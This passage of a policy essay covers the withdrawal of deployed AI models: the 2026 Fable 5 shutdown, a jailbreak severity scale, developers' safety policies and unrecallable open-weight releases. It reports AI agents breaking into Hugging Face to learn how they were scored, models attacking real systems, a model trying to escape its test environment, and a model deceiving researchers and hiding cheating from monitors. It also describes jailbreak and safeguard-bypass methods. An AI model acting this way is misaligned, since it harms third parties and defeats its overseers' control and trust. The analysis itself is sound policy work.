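Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a temporary block on enforcement. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

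"Existential" may be an exaggeration, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown. Still, Legion had done nothing wrong and had no part in the dispute. It argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

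Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never answered that question, so the government could send a similar letter to another developer. A short shutdown could harm that developer's customers too, and end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

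### What defenders lost

Two days after the shutdown, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking the government to reverse it. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, and nearly 150 by June 16. Many signatories were current or former heads of corporate security. They argued that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also argued that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 for secure code review, which any model must be able to do to write safe software, and that taking the best tools from defenders while attackers kept theirs would make everyone less safe.

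They did not reject regulation outright, but they wanted any government restrictions on models to rely on scientific evaluations and a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety required.

*On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), by AI Village, a community of security researchers that helped draft the letter, explains the harm in more detail. Attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster, and many volunteers who maintain widely used software rely on AI coding tools to keep up. Many of these volunteers are not American. AI Village also points out that no current model resists every jailbreak, so the government could not consistently require such resistance without withdrawing all of them.

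But the letter's main argument also weakens its case. If weaker models can do everything the bypass unlocked, defenders can use those models too, and losing Fable 5 hurts them less. Fable 5's classifiers were already sending much of defenders' security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticized some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

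Two smaller groups had the clearest losses. Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5, which did have abilities they could not easily find elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was evaluating them, so an order meant to protect the public interrupted testing for dangers. A government that withdraws a model could avoid this by exempting official testers from the start.

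Stamos and Moussouris also worried about how developers would respond. Moussouris wrote that any fix for the reported behavior would make the model less useful to defenders, and Axios reported that experts feared companies would start removing defensive abilities to avoid punishment. The first fix partly supported these concerns, because the new classifier blocked harmless coding work more often.

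### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way of telling a trivial jailbreak from an emergency. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. It calls the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

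- Capability gain. This measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score is for results that match an expert's work, or greatly speed it up, and could do severe harm. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick the good answers from the bad ones.
- Breadth. A technique that works on many targets or types of attack scores high. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
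- Ease of weaponization. This is about how much effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability. A technique that anyone can look up gets the full score. If it took months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher is keeping it secret, it scores zero.

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the model has produced one exceptionally dangerous result or the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

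Anthropic illustrates the shortcut with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall solely because other tools can now find the same flaw.

### Was a rollback due?

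On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in Amazon's report scores zero for capability gain and is therefore CJS-0. The shortcut matters because the jailbreak might have scored worse on some other measures. It resembled an ordinary request for help with code, so using it probably took little skill, and it may well have worked on more than one piece of software. Its discoverability would have been low at first because Amazon had reported it privately.

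If Sacks's description is accurate, capability gain was high and the jailbreak could have reached one of the top two levels of the scale. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the technique let Fable 5 find or exploit anything that other public models could not. Testers could answer that question, and CAISI would have been an obvious choice to do the testing before the government decided how to respond.

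The scale does not set a response for each level. Anthropic's only firm promise about the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banks, is to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This leaves open whether the model would stay online until the fixes worked.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes closer to a test for rollback. It proposes a similar assessment that also considers whether a jailbreak keeps working through long conversations and extended autonomous tasks. The government would then choose a response in proportion to the risk. From mildest to most severe, the options are patching the jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people who have verified their identity, and cutting off public access.

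Together, the two proposals give a reasonable rule. The developer should fix a CJS-0 or CJS-1 jailbreak with a routine patch. For a more serious one, it should immediately block the whole area of use, even if that causes many false alarms, while it works on a more precise fix. Withdrawing the model is justified only if the jailbreak is severe and no narrower measure will stop it, or if the developer refuses to take one.

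By that rule, Anthropic's evidence would not justify the shutdown. The officials' account could, but mainly because of the alleged refusal. Anthropic might have managed even a severe jailbreak by temporarily sending all security-related coding to Opus 4.8. If Amodei really refused any such step, the government had a much better reason to compel Anthropic to act, though it could still have ordered that step instead of a shutdown.

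The scale has some weaknesses as a basis for legal duties. The developer would usually score its own product, and it has an obvious interest in a low score. A reporting program that Anthropic launched with the scale may help a little. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anybody can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the program doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only cybersecurity. The scale, too, covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help with a jailbreak that unlocked advice on biological weapons. It also rates only what people can make a model do, so it would not cover a model that misbehaves by itself, as Mythos 5 did when it tried to get outside its test environment.

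In late November 2026 Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft, but the company has begun to use similar language about its own products. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. That claim would still be true of a model with several high-severity jailbreaks.

### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic relaxed its safeguards twice in the two months after July. The August update to the biology classifier let Fable 5 explain lab results and symptoms and give health professionals more help with clinical tasks, but virology, toxicology and molecule design remained blocked. Anthropic said it had started with a broad block because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

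Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards on September 1 with the release of Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can use the new model to find software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits, carry out simulated break-ins or search compiled programs for flaws still go to the weaker Opus models. Anthropic expected the average user of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session. In the June report that led to Fable 5's shutdown, the model had mostly found vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic was offering that ability to everyone and, of what the report described, still restricted only the writing of exploit code.

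This counts against the fear that developers would respond to the shutdown by permanently removing defensive abilities. It also makes a cautious response to an uncertain danger easier to justify, because a developer that blocks too much can correct the mistake once it knows more, and legitimate users lose access to an ability for only a few weeks.

Commercial pressure can favor the same changes as better evidence, though, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which prompted a change. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of one company said that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interruptions. People notice a false alarm immediately and can switch to another provider, but they don't know when a classifier has saved them from an attack. Anthropic did commission two outside organizations to test the new cybersecurity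 safeguards before it released Fable 5.1. It also limited the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organizations while it discussed wider access with the government.

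## What developers promise to do about dangers found after release

Anthropic could relax Fable 5's safeguards when it chose because no law specified how strict they had to be. Most leading developers have published a policy on how they will make such decisions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them.

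The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind detail what must happen before the company releases a powerful model. They are much vaguer about what happens if a model already in use proves more dangerous than the company believed. None of the three companies appears to promise in its current policy to withdraw such a model, though Anthropic used to.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

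Until February 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required matching safeguards for models that reached certain levels of capability. If Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) could approve a quicker substitute, such as blocking some answers, using a weaker model for one subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. It expected to do this rarely.

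The promise covered help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, and the automation of AI research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic was still studying those and had set no threshold for them, so the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would not have triggered the promise even if the promise had still been in force.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others continued. Anthropic now lists recommendations for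 the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

This is a better argument against pausing research than against withdrawing a model. A developer that stops training new models for a year may never catch up. One that goes back to last year's model for three weeks loses revenue and some customers, but it keeps the newer weights and its researchers can continue working. Some of those customers might move to a rival's equally dangerous model, which would reduce the benefit of withdrawing. But that depends on the danger and the rival, so it doesn't justify dropping the promise altogether.

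### What the three companies promise now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three policies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

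| If a released model proves more dangerous | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess it | Yes, in a report every three to six months | Yes, on "reasonable evidence" that safeguards are failing | Assessments "may be updated" |
| Add safeguards | Will "maintain or improve" protections against biological and chemical weapons | Expects to keep improving them | Mitigations "may be updated" |
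| Restrict access | No specific promise | No specific promise | No specific promise |
| Withdraw it | Would "strongly consider" a pause | No specific promise | No specific promise |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Can the company change the policy? | Yes, with its board's approval | Yes | Yes |

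OpenAI has the clearest trigger for a reassessment. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It sets no deadline for the review and doesn't say what must follow if the safeguards are insufficient. Taking the model down would be natural, because it would no longer meet OpenAI's standard for release, which requires a model with dangerous capabilities to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

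Anthropic's reports cover every model it offers to the public, and in them the company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a much more capable model, or if a model in use inside the company poses much greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analyzed before. If someone discovers a biological danger in a model already on sale, neither condition applies, so the written analysis could be months away. Anthropic must also keep to the safeguards it describes in a report or disclose that it hasn't.

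On withdrawal, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Nobody doubted that it had this power, but in February the company had dropped its commitment to customers and the public to use it. OpenAI's internal safety group aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is sensible for a jailbreak that a classifier can block, but it biases the group towards keeping a model online.

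These policies also cover only extreme harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The problems with GPT-4o fell far below that threshold, and so did those with Grok's image editing, by any similar standard. The companies have other rules for lesser harms, but OpenAI's framework does not address the kind of problem that led it to roll back GPT-4o.

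All three companies may take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but it must say so publicly, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the rival. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Google DeepMind simply lists rivals' models among the factors it may consider. It is legitimate to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose, but the company making that calculation wants to keep selling the model.

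No outsider can overrule any of these decisions. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. Google DeepMind does aim to tell the authorities if one of its models reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. Anthropic gives the most detail about who decides and has the most elaborate procedure for changing its policy, but the policy still changes often, with nine versions issued since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

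### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of them attacked it over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

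OpenAI described the models as experimental, so customers were apparently not using them in that form. It said the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked. Most of the changes that followed were inside the company. OpenAI isolated its test environments better, tightened their internet access and added monitoring, which Constantin reports requires about 20% more computing. It doesn't appear to have withdrawn any released model.

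OpenAI's next major release was a model with stronger cyber skills. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1 it had decided that Astra was its first model to reach that level, according to *Path to Astra*. At this level, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that same month, with stronger safeguards than before. The highest danger category therefore led to more protection and a short wait, which is roughly what the framework requires.

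Anthropic's case more directly concerns models already in use. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. By the time of the disclosures, approved organizations were using one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, and the public was using its safeguarded version, Fable 5.

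In a separate test in July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, and it says nobody was harmed. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, according to its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

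These results are weak evidence about whether a criminal could misuse Fable 5, because the institute's test did not include the model's classifiers. They matter more to a business that lets the model work alone for hours with internet access. Part of the danger to that business is what the model does without any bad request, which a classifier that looks for bad requests may miss. The best remedy would probably be an upgrade to a better-behaved successor. Anthropic released successors to both models in September, but it doesn't appear to have presented them as a correction or to have withdrawn Mythos 5 or Fable 5 because of the incidents.

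Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and neither is known to have withdrawn a model as a result. None of this clearly broke a promise. The companies investigated, published accounts and improved their testing, and their policies required little more than that. Withdrawing a model from customers also would not have fixed the immediate cause, which was how the developers and their testers had set up the tests.

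### The model that OpenAI never released

In September, OpenAI stopped a model that customers had never used. It confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

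OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra deserves some credit, because the company had already paid to train the model and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But cancelling a release is far easier than withdrawing a model. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only weeks earlier, and no clinic or law firm had built anything on its successor, so OpenAI did not have to give anyone notice. Hardly anyone outside the company had tried GPT-6.1 Astra, unlike GPT-4o, whose users protested when OpenAI retired it.

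Cancelling a release also makes a company look careful, while withdrawing a model suggests that the company has been supplying something dangerous. Anyone hurt in the meantime may use the withdrawal as a reason to sue.

The policies themselves add to the difference, because they place the burden of proof differently before and after release. Suppose OpenAI's safety advisers think there is a 60% chance that a model's safeguards are good enough. If the model is unreleased, they can't say they are confident in the safeguards, so they hold it back while they run more tests. If it is already on sale, the same doubts lead to a review, and customers keep using the model until the review ends.

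Customers' reliance justifies part of this difference, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. A policy could account for both the reliance and the danger by requiring temporary restrictions during a review, as Anthropic's old interim measures did.

Neither a recall nor a cancellation stops OpenAI from running the model on its own computers, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests.

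### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident.

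The suit relies on two kinds of duty. The first comes from California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because the company was building models that cheat, disobey instructions and try to hide this from monitors. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

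That allegation bears on how far the public can rely on voluntary reporting. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose its models' misbehavior, and OpenAI published six reports with it. A company that writes its own reporting rules can reasonably leave out minor incidents, and perhaps many of the 80 were minor. But outsiders can't check that without the full list. California's investigators had powers the public lacks, and Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30.

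The other duty comes from the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. This is a version of the argument that whoever creates a risk must control it. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, so a company couldn't avoid this duty by promising less. But lawyers more often use public nuisance against things like pollution, and OpenAI will presumably argue that one contained incident is not a continuing danger to the community.

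California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000. Counting every user whom OpenAI misled would make it far larger. The orders probably matter more than the penalties for OpenAI's future conduct. The remedies that Xinhua and Boone describe don't include withdrawing a released model, although a court has some freedom to decide how a defendant must abate a nuisance.

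### When a published promise becomes binding

Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and says the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". A company can still become legally bound by what it publishes. If it tells customers that it follows a policy and secretly doesn't, a state can sue it for deception, as California has done over OpenAI's safety claims. The public loses this protection if the company openly drops the promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with de-deployment, because the company then hasn't deceived anyone.

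A company can also make a promise directly to a government official. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. OpenAI can't change that agreement on its own, as it can a policy published on its website.

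In a tort suit, an injured person might claim negligent undertaking, as in one of the ChatGPT suits, or use a company's policy as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. Either risk gives a cautious lawyer reason to advise developers against making firm promises.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is the most direct way to make a developer's policy binding. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

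The companies have responded by keeping their legal commitments separate from their broader ones. Anthropic says it deals with the Act in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. A company that broke its broader policy might therefore not break the Act.

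The Act also mostly holds developers to their own written commitments. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they will respond to critical safety incidents, but they don't have to promise that they would ever withdraw a model. A developer that promises only to review its safeguards can comply by reviewing them and leaving the model online. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have gone further by agreeing to withdraw a model where necessary.

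## Open-weight releases that cannot be undone

A company can keep a promise to withdraw a dangerous model only while it controls the model. Microsoft, Runway and Google have each tried to withdraw an open-weight model or limit its supply, but all three models remained easy to get.

### Microsoft's WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in China published WizardLM-2, a language model made by further training an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Microsoft deleted it from the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* reports that company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. According to Android Authority, the team apologized on April 16 for having "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing.

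By then, several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft could hardly have acted faster, and no law or regulator appears to have required it to act.

Deleting WizardLM-2 also drew attention to it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a post by a company that ran open models for customers, describes a surge of interest from people who presumed the model was toxic. OctoAI kept offering the model and had another firm, Vijil, test it for toxicity. It scored 98.33 on a scale where higher is better, while the Mistral model it was based on scored 89.46.

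OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and the test covered content such as insults, threats and sexual material, not dangerous capabilities. If the result is right, though, the model Microsoft withdrew was less toxic than one anybody could already download, so its release added little risk, although Microsoft did not know that when it published the weights.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

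Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. Almost immediately, Stability AI, which had donated the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. It then withdrew the request, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion opened by julien-c of Hugging Face.

A more serious problem emerged in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train the model, contained links to sexual images of children. The organization behind LAION took the index down immediately. Eight months later it published a version with more than 2,000 links deleted, but this did not change models already trained on the index. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator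 training source, researchers say*.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), AI safety specialists wrote that they had been asking the companies why the model was still available and thought their questions had prompted the removal. Neither account mentions a legal order.

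In the month before Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, people downloaded it there more than 6 million times. It stayed available on Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. A community account also put a copy back on Hugging Face, last updated nine days after Runway's removal. In November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy. If that count covers one month, as Hugging Face's counts normally do, monthly downloads of the site's main copy had fallen by about 60%. The removal may explain some of that fall, but the model was also a year older and had newer competitors.

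### Google's Gemma

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google. In the fall of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn found that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, produced fake links to news articles about such an accusation. By November 3, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google said Gemma was not meant for answering consumers' factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers through its API.

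Senator Marsha Blackburn still objected. In a letter of November 21, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's hosted model, did not invent accusations when asked the same question.

She told Google to shut its AI models down until it could control them. Google could have shut down Gemini, which had answered properly, and the copies of Gemma on its own servers, but not the copies that other people had downloaded. Making a false accusation is not a dangerous capability in the way that helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is, but Google would have been just as unable to shut down those copies if Gemma could have helped with either.

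### What a developer can still do

The developer of an open-weight model can warn people about a dangerous capability. A warning most helps businesses that have built on the model and can replace it or add their own filters. But the developer often doesn't know who they are, because anyone can download the files and pass them on. A public warning also reaches people who want the capability, as the interest in WizardLM-2 suggests.

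A developer that has released a model's weights can still stop hosting the model, which mainly affects casual users. That may be enough for some problems. Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio affected some of the people most likely to mistake an invented answer for a fact, but it would have done little to hinder criminals.

If other platforms agree to remove their copies, the model becomes harder to find, but users can still upload the files elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after payment processors pressured Civitai into banning models designed to imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

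A new license is an even weaker remedy. The license for Stable Diffusion gave users "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights to copy and distribute the model. A developer that regrets such a license can put stricter terms on its next release, and respectable companies will probably follow them. But the original terms still apply to copies of the earlier release, and criminals will ignore the license on either one.

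Finally, the developer can publish a safer version. This works with ordinary software because most users want the security patch, but someone who uses a model for its dangerous capability has a reason to keep the old version. Stability AI says it filtered the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion, but version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face almost two years after its release.

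### Making open weights resist tampering

A developer that can't patch a model later could try to publish weights that lack the dangerous capability and resist attempts to restore it. Trained refusals offer little protection. In AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's.

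Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To simulate an attack, they trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities.

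Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment is less encouraging. An attacker needed about fourteen times as much text to restore knowledge suppressed throughout training as to undo standard unlearning, but that meant roughly fourteen long books instead of one, and a determined group can find that much text. The two experiments used different subjects, models and measures of success, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

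The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents might not need to retrain them. Filtering probably works better for biology, where much of the danger lies in specific knowledge, than for cybersecurity, where an attacker's skills overlap with a good programmer's. Neither filtering nor the switchable modules that Roland and colleagues tested can help with a danger that nobody foresaw before training.

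### Escaping a duty by giving up control

Basing a developer's duty on how much control it has over a deployed model favors developers that give up that control. If two companies' models turn out to be able to plan serious cyberattacks, the company that hosts its model must pay for a better classifier, while the company that published its weights has almost no duty to act, even though publishing them left the public less protected.

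Lawmakers have sometimes drawn the line this way. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 limited its shutdown requirement to models the developer still controlled, and the European Union's liability directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. Probably few companies publish weights just to avoid a duty, since they also lose hosting revenue. But a rule like this gives an undecided company one more reason to publish.

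The most natural reply is to move the duty to the release decision, when the developer still has full control. People blame a drunk driver for drinking beforehand, even if the driver was unable to steer at the moment of the crash. Similarly, a developer can be responsible for having released a model it can't recall. O'Brien and colleagues call their own deployment corrections "largely unenforceable" for open models, so the developer has to do the equivalent work before release. That means testing the model as attackers will use it, with its refusals trained away and extra training on dangerous material.

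Some developers already offer a model some time before publishing its weights. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay open weights. The weights were public by mid-September. Moonshot, another Chinese company, began serving Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

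During such a delay, outsiders can look for problems while the developer can still fix them. But twelve days is short, and a company that has announced the date will find it awkward to change its mind. Judging by Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 still lacked strong safeguards after the delay.

Even a careful developer will miss some dangers before release, and it knows it won't be able to fix them once the weights are public. A stricter rule would therefore require the developer to show that the benefits of publishing the weights, compared with hosting the model, are worth that risk.

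Taken literally, this would stop nearly all open releases, because nobody can rule out an unknown danger. A more sensible rule would require a stronger justification the further a model goes beyond the open models already available. On toxicity, WizardLM-2 would have passed easily. The first open model with a new level of skill at cyberattacks would need a much stronger justification. The weakness of this rule is that many small advances can add up to a large one. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly stronger than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little.

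### Companies that host the copies

The law could also hold companies responsible for the copies they run. A business that runs an open model for its customers has much the same control over its copy as OpenAI has over ChatGPT. OctoAI, for instance, could have put a classifier in front of WizardLM-2 or stopped serving it. Holding such businesses responsible would protect against misuse by many users, because most people don't own enough computing power to run the strongest open models themselves.

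This protection would not stop a criminal group that rents computers and runs the weights itself, and it may also be temporary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

Sites that only distribute the files have less control, since they can't see what people do after downloading them. The IEEE Spectrum article argues that platforms should remove any model known to have been trained on child sexual abuse material or capable of producing it. The first criterion is reasonably clear, but the second could cover many ordinary image generators. Civitai, by contrast, said it would remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse, which is too strict a condition for a site that will rarely see such evidence.

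### The case for open weights

A developer can't recall an open model, and for many users this is an advantage. AISI counts it as a benefit that providers can't change or retire a model someone else already holds. The clinic that sorts patients' messages could keep the same open model for as long as it liked, and run it without sending their medical details to another company.

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that this benefit matters in practice. Legion LegalTech lost the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 one day after the government's order. A customer who moved to GLM-5.2 would have had a weaker model, but neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have switched it off.

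Open weights also make scrutiny easier. AISI lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the middle of its evaluation, which can't happen with a model it has downloaded. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Competition lowers prices as well. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help both honest security teams and attackers.

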